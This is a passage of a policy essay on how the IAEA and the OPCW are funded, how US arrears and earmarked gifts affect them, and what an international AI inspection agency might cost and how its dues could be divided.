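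In October 2026, there was a sign that the IAEA might be losing its protection. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker 2026) discusses two non-proliferation agencies that the State Department had identified as directly advancing American national security, almost certainly the IAEA and the chemical weapons agency. Andrea Stricker works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank with no obvious motive to embarrass the administration over UN funding. But the claim is second-hand, as "reportedly" in the title indicates, and it doesn't establish how much money the IAEA would lose. The evidence about the chemical weapons agency is much firmer.

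### The chemical weapons agency in 2026

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons. Like the IAEA, it does highly technical verification work funded by mandatory dues from its members. Its budget is less than a fifth of the IAEA's regular budget.

On 23 November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), told members that it was in a "precarious situation". It was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, according to Al-Monitor's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). In an email to staff a few days earlier, she did not name the United States but blamed the largest payer, which had not paid its full contribution for 2026.

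Gregory Koblentz, an American expert on biological and chemical weapons, told Reuters that by October the United States had paid 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year. If it has paid nothing since, it still owes €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the amount missing. The OPCW had also used up its €8 million reserve, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

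Dallafior said that the organisation would pause operations in December to take stock and revise its plans for 2027. The pause would suspend capacity-building for members and deployments to Syria, where inspectors have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Voluntary contributions pay for part of this work, but it was to stop anyway because the compulsory budget that supports it had run out. The IAEA's donor-funded programmes face the same risk, since they rely on staff and offices that assessed contributions pay for.

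It is unclear whether the United States was refusing to pay the OPCW or only paying late. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) described American funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons as "halted". When asked about the missing dues on 24 November, a State Department spokesperson neither promised nor refused payment. The spokesperson declined to comment on particular contributions and said the department cared about both the OPCW's mission and efficient use of its budget, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026), a Japanese account of the dispute.

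Another possible explanation is that the State Department simply paid what the stopgap law had released. The law covers about a fifth of the American fiscal year, and the United States had paid about a fifth of its contribution, though the match may be a coincidence. If this explanation is right, more money could follow once Congress approves a full year's spending, but the OPCW could not wait to find out.

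This matters for the IAEA because the American plan of 2025 had put both organisations in the same favoured group, and a year later the other was preparing to suspend operations. If the United States paid only 20% of its 2026 contribution to the IAEA, the shortfall would be about €88 million, or more than two months' spending.

### Would a larger reserve help?

Members have yet to agree on the Secretariat's proposal for a Working Capital Fund of one-twelfth of the regular budget. In May 2026 the EU called a reserve of that size "a common good practice" and said it hoped for a consensus in the talks planned for 2027. The agency will therefore probably begin 2027 with its current reserve.

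A larger reserve would make the agency's cash last between two and three weeks longer. If the United States alone had not paid, the cash would last until the end of October instead of the middle of the month. If China had not paid either, it would last until about 22 August instead of early August. The extra weeks could matter a great deal in a year when the money is already on its way, but the cash would still run out before December.

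The OPCW's experience is discouraging. Its €8 million reserve ran out before the end of November, even though it equalled almost 10% of the organisation's annual budget, a larger share than the one-twelfth (8.3%) that the IAEA is asking for.

The IAEA would also have to persuade members to fund the €21.6 million increase. If the Secretariat divided it by the usual scale, the United States would owe about €5.4 million and China €4.2 million, so the two countries whose delays make the reserve necessary would supply 44% of the increase. The increase is larger than the €16.8 million price adjustment that members refused for 2026, although filling a reserve is a one-time cost. After each use of the reserve, the agency could refill it only when members paid their overdue contributions.

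Borrowing has a similar limitation. A bank might lend against a contribution that arrives every November, but it would be much more reluctant to lend against one that the United States is deliberately withholding.

The UN's rules required it to return unspent money to members, even if it had underspent only because members hadn't paid their dues. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly voted to change this rule for a four-year trial. A similar change could do little for the IAEA, because it left only 0.2% of its regular budget, less than €1 million, unused in 2025.

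Members could also charge interest on late contributions. The International Telecommunication Union, another UN body, charges 3% a year for the first six months and 6% after that. At those rates, the United States would owe the IAEA about €3.3 million if it paid its contribution nine months late. The interest would at least compensate the agency for the use of its money, but a government that refuses to pay its contribution is unlikely to pay interest on it.

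### Would losing the vote?

The only sanction for unpaid dues is losing the vote once arrears reach two years. According to the column in The Korea Times, this has deterred prolonged default so far. The threat is real for the United States, which uses its Board votes to press for resolutions on Iran.

But the agency could be in serious trouble long before the United States reached the threshold. Two years of American contributions come to about €220 million, enough to run the agency for six months.

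The rule may also encourage a government to pay just enough to stay below the limit. The UN Charter has a similar rule. According to RTVI's *«Позволит кораблю продержаться на плаву»* (2026), a Russian retelling of a Reuters report, former UN official Eugene Chen thought the United States could lose its General Assembly vote in January 2027 if it made no new contributions. In August, Washington promised $725 million, less than a fifth of its debt by the UN's count, but it had paid none of the promised money by 21 August. A partial payment could preserve the US vote under the rule and still leave the UN owed billions.

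Lowering the threshold to one year would make the IAEA's rule harder to evade. But this would require amending the Statute, and a much less controversial amendment, on two-year budgets, has been pending for decades.

### The case for withholding and the case against

American officials defend the delayed payments to the UN as leverage. In April 2026 Washington told the UN that it would not release the money unless the organisation cut costs and acted to limit China's influence, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026). By August the State Department was claiming that American pressure had brought about historic reforms, including the first real budget cut in the UN's history, with savings of nearly $1 billion.

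The UN did cut its 2026 budget by about 9% and move more than 2,000 jobs to cheaper cities. It is uncertain how much credit Washington can claim, because the UN was already running out of money and had its own reform programme, though American arrears were a large part of the reason for the shortage. The State Department's figure of a billion dollars in savings also seems high. A 9.2% cut that leaves a budget of $3.45 billion saves about $350 million in a year, so the department must be counting other savings or several years at once.

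Brett Schaefer, who sat from 2019 to 2021 on the UN committee that works out how much each member pays, told GZERO Media that it wasn't unreasonable for the United States and China to want more control. A country that pays a quarter of the budget but has only one of 180 votes can feel that others are spending its money.

Grossi has come close to this view. In Washington in August 2026, as TASS quoted him in substance, he said that the United States did not like the way the UN was going and that its decision to withhold or delay payments was something "I don't find illogical". In the same answer he said that assessed contributions were an obligation that governments should meet. He added that members of the Geneva Group agreed in private with much of the American criticism, but that none was offering to pay America's share.

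He was talking about the UN, which he was a candidate to lead. The United States can veto the appointment of a Secretary-General, so he had good reason to be tactful. Even so, the remark was awkward because his agency had asked its members two months earlier to pay in full. A government unhappy with the IAEA could also call withholding its dues a logical response.

In the Korea Times column, John Carlson and John Tilemann, two former Australian officials, take the opposite view. They call the delays by the United States and China "bullying behaviour" that could distort the agency's priorities. They also think the delays are unfair to countries such as Japan, South Korea and Australia, which pay on time and get a less reliable agency in return. China's UN mission made a similar argument against the United States in April, when it said unpaid American dues were the "root cause" of the UN's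 difficulties, although China owed the UN hundreds of millions of dollars that summer.

The case for withholding dues is weaker at the IAEA than at the UN. Members have already frozen the agency's budget, which is the main thing a government worried about waste would demand. Large payers can also block an increase on the Board if enough of them agree. The United States has published no list of reforms it wants from the IAEA in exchange for its dues, whereas in 1982 the agency knew what it had to do to get the money back.

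## How far payment brings influence

A contributor has influence over the IAEA only if the agency or its members act differently because of the money. In 1983 the United States got what it wanted from the agency by withholding its dues. Its recent late payments have helped cause cash shortages, but the agency has made no known concession in response. Donors' influence is easy to overestimate because they mostly pay for work that the Secretariat already wants to do.

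The table compares the six cases by that standard.

| Case | Type of money | Who controls it | What payers could obtain | What they did obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ceiling | Regular budget | Members, by two-thirds majority | A block on growth, if enough of them agree | Little real growth since 1985; a freeze for 2026 and 2027 |
| Division of the bill | Regular budget | Members, by two-thirds majority | More inspections; a smaller share of their cost | 21.7% more for verification by 2007; an end to most of the discount, after a delay |
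| Nuclear security | 85% gifts in the 2026 plan | Donors, within a plan that the Board approves | A programme that other members would not fund | Most of the programme, with conditions on over 90% of gifts in 2024 |
| Safeguards | Regular budget for inspections; gifts for many tools and some work in Iran | The agency decides on inspections; donors decide which requests to accept | A choice of tools and experts; possibly a say in findings | American-designed instruments; posts for their own experts; no known change to a finding |
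| Technical cooperation | A voluntary fund and separate gifts | The Board approves projects; donors pick extra ones to fund | Priority for favoured fields; less help for disliked recipients | New initiatives on cancer and food; almost no effect on Cuba |
| Unpaid dues | Regular budget, withheld | The debtor, until it pays | A concession in exchange for payment | An assurance about Israel in 1983; no known concession since 2023 |

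Payers can seek influence over the size of the budget, which programmes grow, how the agency runs a programme, and what inspectors conclude. The six cases give clear examples of the first two and weaker examples of the third. None of the cases provides evidence that payment changed an inspector's conclusion.

### Holding down the budget

Large payers have had more influence over the size of the budget than over anything else, though part of this power comes from their votes. Any twelve governors can block a budget, however little their countries pay. The 2013 talks are a better test of what money adds, because the United States had only one vote on the Board and took a harder line than its usual partners, yet the other members waited for months until it changed its position. They probably would not have waited for a country that pays a few thousand euros.

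Major contributors can generally hold spending down more easily than they can raise it. The United States and the EU have called for more funding for nuclear security from the regular budget, but nuclear security's share of that budget has hardly changed since 2018. Moving money to a new priority requires a two-thirds majority.

Withholding dues can reduce a budget further. Schaefer (2026), in *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*, told a committee of the US Congress that American withholding had reduced the UN's regular budget by $270 million and eliminated more than 2,900 posts. He said financial pressure had historically been the most effective way to impose restraint on the UN. His best example is the Helms–Biden agreement, in which the US offered to pay its arrears in return for a lower assessment and management reforms.

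Schaefer advocates this tactic, and the UN had other reasons to save money. But he criticises how Washington now uses it. The Trump administration held back most payments to UN bodies during a review that was supposed to take 180 days. More than a year later, it had announced decisions on only a quarter of the organisations concerned, mostly without giving reasons. Schaefer wants the United States to publish its conditions and pay when organisations meet them. By that standard, late payment gives Washington little leverage over the IAEA, which has no published conditions to meet.

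### Choosing which programmes grow

Nuclear security is the clearest example of an IAEA programme that grew because donors wanted it. Without donors, it would be about a seventh of its planned size. They added to the agency's work without having to persuade other members to cut anything, which makes their influence easier to obtain and to accept.

*Financing the United Nations* (Bayram and Graham, 2017) examines why governments give voluntarily, using two experiments and a study of American funding of the UN from 1945 to the 1980s. A state was more likely to give voluntarily when it disagreed with the governing coalition (the members whose votes decide) about what the organisation should do or what it could afford, and more likely to provide mandatory funding when it agreed. Disagreement over policy was particularly important in explaining the recent growth of earmarking.

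The study's explanation of why donors choose voluntary funding fits nuclear security well, because some developing countries opposed giving it more money from the regular budget. It fits safeguards equipment less well, because hardly anyone disputes that inspectors need cameras, and the disagreement is mostly about cost. The study doesn't measure how much influence donors get.

Erin Graham (2024) reports in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* that donors earmarked 61% of the UN system's $60 billion in 2021, and that the governing bodies had no direct control over how the earmarked money was spent. The UN's early aid programmes also relied on voluntary money, but their rules prohibited earmarks. Members began to relax those rules in the 1960s, after countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden offered money for specific purposes. These countries meant their gifts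 to supplement general funding, but decades later donors were using earmarked gifts as a substitute for it.

The IAEA has moved partway toward earmarked funding. Contributors to the Technical Cooperation Fund still can't choose what it pays for. Outside that fund, the agency received about €167 million in voluntary contributions in 2024, or 23% of its revenue. Even if donors earmarked all of it, the earmarked share would be far below the UN system's 61%. In nuclear security, however, the earmarked share is higher than the UN system's.

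A few donors can also control much of the voluntary money. Three donors gave 38% of all voluntary funding to the UN system in 2022, according to Global Observatory's *Why UN Financing Matters For Effective Multilateralism* (2024).

The best-documented parallel is the World Health Organization (WHO). *Trojan Multilateralism* (Sridhar and Woods, 2013) is named after gifts that let wealthy governments pursue their own aims through an international organisation. It compares how WHO spent its regular and extrabudgetary money, and examines the rules of WHO and the World Bank. Extrabudgetary money rose from 48.8% of WHO's budget in 1998–99 to 77.3% in 2008–09. The table gives the paper's percentages for 2008–09, with amounts calculated from WHO's total budget of $4.2 billion.

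| Purpose | Regular money | Extrabudgetary money |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 25%, about $240 million | 60%, about $1,960 million |
| Non-communicable diseases | 8%, about $77 million | 3.9%, about $127 million |
| Injuries | 4.7%, about $45 million | 3.4%, about $111 million |

Sridhar and Woods consider the priorities of WHO's regular budget closer to the burden of disease than those of donors. Donors strongly favoured infectious diseases, which took just over half of WHO's regular and donor funds combined. But donors also gave more for non-communicable diseases than the regular budget did. The figures show that donors changed the balance of WHO's work, but not that other programmes lost money.

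Something similar could easily happen in the IAEA's nuclear security and technical cooperation work, where donors choose from long lists of tasks. It is less likely in inspections, because safeguards agreements determine most of what the agency has to check and members pay for nearly all of it.

Sridhar and Woods also describe voluntary payments that brought influence well beyond the programme they were for. The United States used threats to its contributions to the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries to seek changes across the whole bank. The fund accounted for only about a quarter of the bank's lending. In the late 1970s the bank promised not to lend to Vietnam, and in 1993 the United States linked its support for the fund to the creation of an independent inspection panel. An IAEA donor could likewise threaten to stop paying for nuclear security unless the agency made a change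 in safeguards. None of the six cases includes such a threat, although a government could make one in private.

### How the agency runs a programme

Donors affect the IAEA's daily work through the conditions they set, the experts they send and the reports they require. Some of these effects are intended, as when a donor chooses which countries get help. Others are unintended, as when short-term funding led nuclear security staff to leave for more permanent jobs.

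In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) studied the effects of such arrangements at the World Bank and four other development bodies. They used evaluators' ratings of 7,571 projects and allowed for differences between countries, sectors and years. Evaluators rated the organisation's own work about 0.06 points lower, on a six-point scale, when earmarked money paid for at least part of a project. Supervising an earmarked World Bank project cost about one and a half times as much as supervising a comparable one without earmarks.

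The difference in ratings is small and uneven. More than four-fifths of the projects were at the World Bank, and the African Development Bank was the only other body with a statistically significant effect of its own. The effect did not extend to whether projects achieved good outcomes. Donors may also choose weaker projects for political reasons, in which case the choice of project, not the earmark, lowers the rating. A second method, meant to correct for this, gave a much larger difference of almost half a point, but it relies on the assumption that a loan type's popularity with donors affects the ratings only through earmarking.

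Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, compared 32 development organisations using 64 assessments made by a network of governments from 2009 to 2021. Organisations with a larger share of earmarked money scored lower on planning, management and learning. When the share was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much organisations differ), the score was over a third of a standard deviation lower. Earmarking had no measurable effect on the results the organisations achieved.

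Both studies are about development work, so they apply most directly to the IAEA's technical cooperation. The administrative burden probably extends to safeguards and nuclear security. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya note that WHO wrote 3,000 interim and final reports for individual donors in 2016, and that short contracts threatened continuity at UN Women. GAO found the same two problems in the IAEA's nuclear security division, on a smaller scale.

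The findings on quality are harder to apply to inspections. An evaluator can visit a school that a donor paid for and judge whether it works. An inspection is good if it would have caught a country diverting nuclear material, which an evaluator can't observe if the country isn't diverting any.

Linnér and Reinsberg (2026), in *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations*, describe more recent studies that compared similar areas within countries. Projects paid for with unearmarked money did more for local economic growth and human development than earmarked ones. Linnér and Reinsberg conclude that earmarked money generates plenty of activity but poor results. That is a stronger claim than the two studies above support, and Reinsberg is summarising his own research. The comparison could be useful for the IAEA's cancer or farming projects, but it has no obvious equivalent for safeguards.

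The direction of cause is also uncertain. Earmarking may weaken an organisation's management, but weak management may also lead to earmarking, because a government that distrusts the management has a good reason to earmark its money. *Resourcing international organisations* similarly suggests that funding contributes to the fragmentation of the wider UN system but may not be the initial cause.

Staff may also welcome earmarks. In *UN Staff Prefer Earmarked Funds for Their Own Work*, Heinzel, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya report a survey experiment that asked employees of six UN organisations how desirable they found different kinds of earmarking. Staff preferred money that supported their own area, though this did not lead them to favour a larger budget for the whole organisation. If IAEA managers think the same way, the head of a programme popular with donors has little reason to want contributions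 pooled across programmes.

Governments can gain influence by supplying staff as well as money. *Siloes of influence* (Reinsberg and Heinzel, 2026) introduces a collection of studies on how governments use both to gain control over international organisations. It concludes that earmarked funding and staff supplied by individual governments can undermine an organisation's expert authority. The "cost-free" experts in the IAEA's safeguards department are staff of this kind. But sending an expert does not necessarily give a government a say in the department's conclusions, and the collection's evidence on other organisations can't show whether it does at the IAEA.

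### What inspectors conclude

An inspection agency is useful only if governments that distrust each other believe its findings. Sridhar and Woods make this argument about disease monitoring, where countries must trust an agency before they give it information or act on what it publishes. A government that secretly bought a finding from the IAEA would risk making all the agency's other findings worthless, including those the government agreed with. This gives large contributors a reason for restraint, although a government in a crisis may care more about the finding it needs immediately.

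Direct evidence on this kind of influence is scarce. *A Political Economy of International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2024) studies it using a mathematical model of an organisation that finances projects. In the model, the secretariat biases its recommendations towards the most powerful state even though it doesn't share that state's aims. The bias is smaller when the secretariat has more expertise. In a later version, Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026) add that all states have a reason to take part only if the secretariat's expertise stays within a limit.

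The point about expertise is relevant here, although a model is not evidence that any real secretariat behaves this way, and recommending a project differs from reporting what inspectors found. When inspectors have good measurements, it is hard to distort a conclusion unnoticed. They have more room for judgement when they have little evidence, as in Iran since June 2025.

### Iraq in 2003

In 2003 the IAEA contradicted its largest contributor, the United States, on part of the case for war with Iraq. The Bush administration said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which it believed were for uranium centrifuges, and reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. IAEA inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 under a Security Council resolution.

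On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, told the Security Council that after three months of inspections, inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. They had found no sign that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for anything but rockets, and the documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies set up to search for weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

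The United States could have retaliated through the budget, since the Board set up its working group on the 2004 budget that same month. Instead, in July the United States joined the consensus for the 2003 budget deal, which gave the agency much more money for verification. In 2005 it tried to change the agency's leadership by opposing a third term for ElBaradei, but dropped its objection after failing to win enough support.

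The Iraq case shows that paying the most does not guarantee a country the conclusion it wants. The United States provided a quarter of the regular budget and cared intensely about the agency's conclusion on Iraq, but did not get the one it wanted. The agency suffered no visible financial penalty.

But the agency could resist American pressure more easily because its large contributors were divided, with France, Germany, Russia and China opposing the rush to war. A finding that angered all the large contributors at once would be a harder test. The most important American claims were also unusually easy to check. Inspectors could examine the tubes and the factories that used them, and forged documents contain mistakes that others can verify.

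The dispute also showed a form of leverage that has little to do with payment. The agency got the Niger documents only in February 2003, after the United States had made the allegation publicly. A government with useful intelligence can decide whether and when inspectors see it. The IAEA would depend on such governments even if every member paid an equal share.

One public act of defiance also does not show how the agency makes its quieter decisions, such as which leads to follow first, how strongly to word a report or whom to appoint. An American diplomatic cable from October 2009, which WikiLeaks later published, gives some reason to doubt the agency's independence in such decisions. It reported that Yukiya Amano, who was about to succeed ElBaradei, had told the US ambassador that he was on the American side on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and the handling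 of Iran.

The cable is one diplomat's account of what the newly chosen Amano said to an important government, and he may have been exaggerating to please his listener. It contains nothing about money and no evidence that he altered a finding. Still, the largest contributor has no need to threaten the budget if the Director General already agrees with it. Helping to choose such a person may bring more influence over findings than any earmarked gift, and it would not appear in the accounts.

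### The case for letting payers choose

Without earmarked contributions, an IAEA activity may get no money at all, because a dozen governors can keep it out of the regular budget for reasons unrelated to its merits. Voluntary contributions let donors bypass those governors, though the Board as a whole still has to accept the gift. Critics of earmarking often compare it instead with a budget in which all members decide together how to spend the money.

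This is a good argument for the Nuclear Security Fund, which has helped countries at their request. But only governments with money to spare can pay for work that is kept out of the compulsory budget. Large contributors can keep development projects out, just as developing countries can keep security work out, but most developing countries can't then raise tens of millions of euros to fund those projects themselves.

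Members fix the IAEA's budget in advance and seldom increase it, so voluntary contributions also help the agency pay for unexpected work. After the interim agreement with Iran, donors could pay for the extra inspections without waiting for the next budget. Linnér and Reinsberg want less earmarking, but they acknowledge the common defence that it brings in extra money and lets governments show taxpayers what they paid for.

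How well this insurance works depends on the conditions attached to it. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya cite research which found that humanitarian agencies without flexible funds responded more slowly to emergencies because they had no money to start work with. During the Covid-19 pandemic, agencies with flexible multi-year funding could shift quickly towards health care and hygiene. Earmarked money is more useful once donors have recognised an emergency, but donors can lose interest before the emergency ends. Contributions to the IAEA for assistance to Ukraine fell in 2024, while the war continued.

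The United States can make the best case for a fair return on its payments. According to Schaefer, it gave the UN system $14.3 billion in 2024, as much as 183 other countries combined. Only $3.2 billion of that was assessed, and the rest was voluntary. China gave $2.2 billion in assessed contributions and $265 million in voluntary ones. Graham, who regrets the loss of collective control, disagrees with critics who say that wealthy states lack influence in the UN. She argues that these states can hardly complain about equal voting while earmarking most of their contributions for their own priorities.

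A government that gives far more than it owes can reasonably ask for a say in how the agency spends the extra money. That money is voluntary, and a donor that can't choose between funding cancer clinics and border detectors may fund neither. The argument is weaker for the regular budget, where a country's share reflects its wealth and the largest payers already have near-permanent seats on the Board. It fails for inspectors' findings, whoever paid for the cameras, because those findings are meant for every member. A country deciding whether it can safely do without nuclear weapons has to rely on what inspectors report about its neighbours.

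## Paying for an international AI agency

Many people who want an international agency for AI take the IAEA as their model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency that, like the IAEA, would set standards, monitor and inspect, and share the technology's benefits. Its auditors might eventually enter data centres, where companies train and run AI systems on specialised chips. The IAEA's experience is a good reason to decide who will pay these auditors before hiring them.

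### What the proposals say about money

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI considered an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but decided against recommending one for now. Its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, explained that nobody had yet made the case for such an agency and that governments had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". The advisory body thought this could change if the risks became more serious, for example if developers seemed likely to build systems that nobody could control.

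Instead, the advisers recommended a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. It would draw first on existing UN resources and borrow some staff from other UN bodies. The advisers also recommended a global fund to help poorer countries use AI. Governments and companies would contribute money, computing time and data.

The Secretary-General suggested in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) that the fund start with $1 billion to $3 billion to help the countries with the least AI capacity over two to four years. That would be at least $250 million a year, about two and a half times the yearly target of the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund. All contributions would be voluntary and would pay for chips, data, training and national plans, not inspections.

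IAEA members must fund inspections, but their contributions to development work are voluntary. The UN's financing plans for AI so far include only voluntary contributions.

Two draft treaties do include compulsory funding for inspections. One appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI much smarter than humans an extinction risk. It would set up a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban large training runs, the computations that produce AI models. Only members of the coalition's Executive Council, at first those two countries, would pay for its regular budget. They would set their own shares and adopt the budget by consensus.

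The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that makes the same case, has a related draft called *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Under Article III, every party would pay on a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling that the Executive Council would set. If the council couldn't reach consensus on a matter of substance within 24 hours, a majority of those present could decide.

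These voting rules matter as much as the scale. Twelve governors are needed to block a budget at the IAEA, whereas either of the two council members could block one alone under Scher and colleagues' draft. Proposals without consensus would fail under the draft, but it doesn't specify whether the agency would then keep last year's budget or have none.

### How the UN pays for its AI panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They summarise research on AI's capabilities and risks but have no power to inspect anything.

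The panel charges no membership dues. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asks the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates". It also encourages governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, including for the travel of participants from developing countries.

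The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI therefore has to draw its staff from UN offices that already have other work, and the UN's budget cuts and cash shortages affect it too. It has still issued a preliminary report, according to its announcement. A body that mainly reviews published research can work with borrowed staff for a while.

A June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) encouraged voluntary contributions without requiring disclosure, but governments agreed in the final resolution that contributions must be public. If the UN publishes the amounts as well as the names, it will be more open about the panel's donors than the IAEA is about donors to its Nuclear Security Fund.

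Panel members have to declare conflicts of interest, and no more than two can have the same nationality or affiliation. These rules don't stop AI companies from paying for the panel, which assesses the risks of their products, and the Assembly put no limit on what a company may give. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* warns that technology sponsors could turn money into political influence, and calls for rules against this in any new UN fund for AI.

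The United States opposes even this limited arrangement. The Inquirer reported that an American official said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Because the United States objects to a panel of scientists, it is unlikely to volunteer soon to pay for inspectors in American data centres.

### What inspection might cost

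The cost of an inspection agency would depend on what it had to check, and Scher and colleagues describe this in unusual detail. Their agreement would cover any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agency would have to do the following, among other things:

- keep a register of these chips, which governments would update every 90 days
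- approve transfers of chips and oversee their destruction
- track new chips from the factory until someone installs them in a monitored data centre
- check how data centres use their chips
- examine the code and data for medium-sized training runs before they start
- help make sure that researchers aren't working on banned topics.

Much of this would need people on site. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) found that many of the ideal technical methods for checking an AI agreement were not yet feasible, but physical inspections of data centres could often replace them. Relying on inspections would make an agreement possible sooner, but the agency would have to pay inspectors every year for work that equipment might eventually do.

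The IAEA's costs are a starting point for estimating what an international AI agency would cost. The IAEA plans to spend €223.7 million on verification in 2026, if donors provide their part. Scher and colleagues count more than 700 declared nuclear facilities under its monitoring, so this is about €320,000 per facility. In Iran, it plans to spend €17.4 million on 27 sites, or about €640,000 per site.

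An AI agency might need a much heavier presence. In Scher and colleagues' plan, inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people. If every site had two such posts and each inspector cost €200,000 a year, including travel and overheads, a site would cost €2 million a year. The table shows the total annual cost, in € million, at each of these three rates for different numbers of sites.

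| Sites | At the IAEA's average | At the rate for Iran | With two inspectors always present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 64 | 200 |
| 500 | 160 | 320 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 320 | 640 | 2,000 |

These figures are rough illustrations, and the cost depends heavily on the number of sites and how closely the agency watches them. The IAEA's whole regular budget of €442.1 million would pay for permanent inspectors at about 220 data centres.

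Other costs look smaller. Buying 1,000 H100s to test AI models itself would have cost the agency about $31 million in 2025, before buildings and electricity. That is five times the IAEA's yearly capital budget, but spread over four years it comes to less than $8 million a year. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to ban. If each interviewer saw two people a week, interviewing 10,000 of them once a year would take about 110 interviewers and cost about €22 million. Few companies make advanced chips, so monitoring the factories should cost less than monitoring the data centres.

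Some of the expense would not appear in the agency's accounts. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services to check compliance, and their inspectors would have to approve each medium-sized training run in person. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into monitored data centres within 120 days.

The examples below assume a budget of €400 million a year, enough for permanent inspectors at 200 sites, and an exchange rate of one dollar to the euro.

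### Dues on a UN-type scale

The simplest way to divide the agency's budget is to copy the UN. Each member's share would be its UN rate divided by the sum of all members' UN rates. If every UN member joined, the United States would owe €88 million, China €80 million, Japan €28 million and a country on the lowest rate €4,000.

If the United States stayed out, the remaining members' rates would add up to 78%, so China would owe 20.004 ÷ 78, or 25.6% of the budget. That is €103 million, unless a ceiling shifted some of it to other members. The agency would then depend on China more than on any other member, which would confirm what American officials say they fear about international bodies.

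If the United States and China were the only funders, as Scher and colleagues propose, and split the cost in proportion to their UN rates, they would owe €210 million and €190 million respectively. An advantage over the IAEA's system is that when both governments agreed the agency needed more inspectors, they could pay for them without persuading dozens of others. But the agency would have no other source of money if the two governments fell out, and it would most need to keep working when they distrusted each other.

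Compulsory dues would protect an AI agency's inspections from donors' changing interests, as they largely do at the IAEA. But finance ministries would have the same reasons to freeze the budget as they do at the IAEA, and dues could arrive late, since the two largest payers already pay their UN dues late. A rule that the IAEA lacks could help by continuing last year's budget, adjusted for inflation, until members agreed on a new one.

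### Dues that follow AI capacity

A scale could also take account of how much AI each country has. One formula is

share = (1 − *w*) × UN rate + *w* × share of the world's AI computing capacity

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the United States had 60% of the world's capacity, China 20% and everyone else 20%. These are invented figures, chosen to show the effect of the formula. The bills, in € million, would be as follows.

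| | UN rates only (*w* = 0) | Half and half (*w* = 0.5) | Capacity only (*w* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 88 | 164 | 240 |
| China | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Everyone else | 232 | 156 | 80 |
| US and Chinese share | 42% | 61% | 80% |

The case for this is that countries that create more work for inspectors would pay more, unlike at the IAEA. A small country with no large data centres could reasonably refuse to pay for inspecting other countries' data centres.

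But the scale would put most of the bill on the two countries that inspectors would visit most. A government that disliked the inspectors' findings could stop paying and close much of the agency without formally leaving the agreement. The next table shows roughly when the agency would run out of cash if the United States paid nothing, everyone else paid in January, and the agency had a reserve of one-twelfth of its budget.

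| Scale | US share | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| UN rates, all UN members | 22% | Mid-November |
| Half UN rates, half capacity | 41% | Early September |
| UN rates, only the US and China pay | 52% | Late July |
| Capacity only | 60% | Late June |

A ceiling on the largest share would be only a limited help. If the agency capped the American share at 25% and raised the others in proportion, as the IAEA does, China's share would rise from 20% to 37.5%. China would pay €150 million and the United States €100 million, although the United States had three times China's capacity. If the agency capped both countries' shares at 25%, the rest of the world would pay €200 million instead of €80 million.

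The agency would also base its bills on its own inspection data. The more chips a government declared in the register, the more it would owe. The saving from hiding chips is probably too small to tempt anyone. If the world had ten million H100s' worth of chips, a tenth of the American ones would be worth about $19 billion at 2025 prices, and hiding them would save the United States €10 million a year. The greater danger is that a government caught with undeclared chips could claim it was only a billing dispute. The agency could avoid this by basing its charges on outside estimates of capacity, averaged over several years.

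Basing the bill on AI revenue instead would keep it separate from the chip register. But revenue is harder to assign to a country, because a company can develop a model in one country, run it in another and book the sales in a third. Governments would also have to agree how much of a large technology company's income comes from AI.

### A levy on chips or developers

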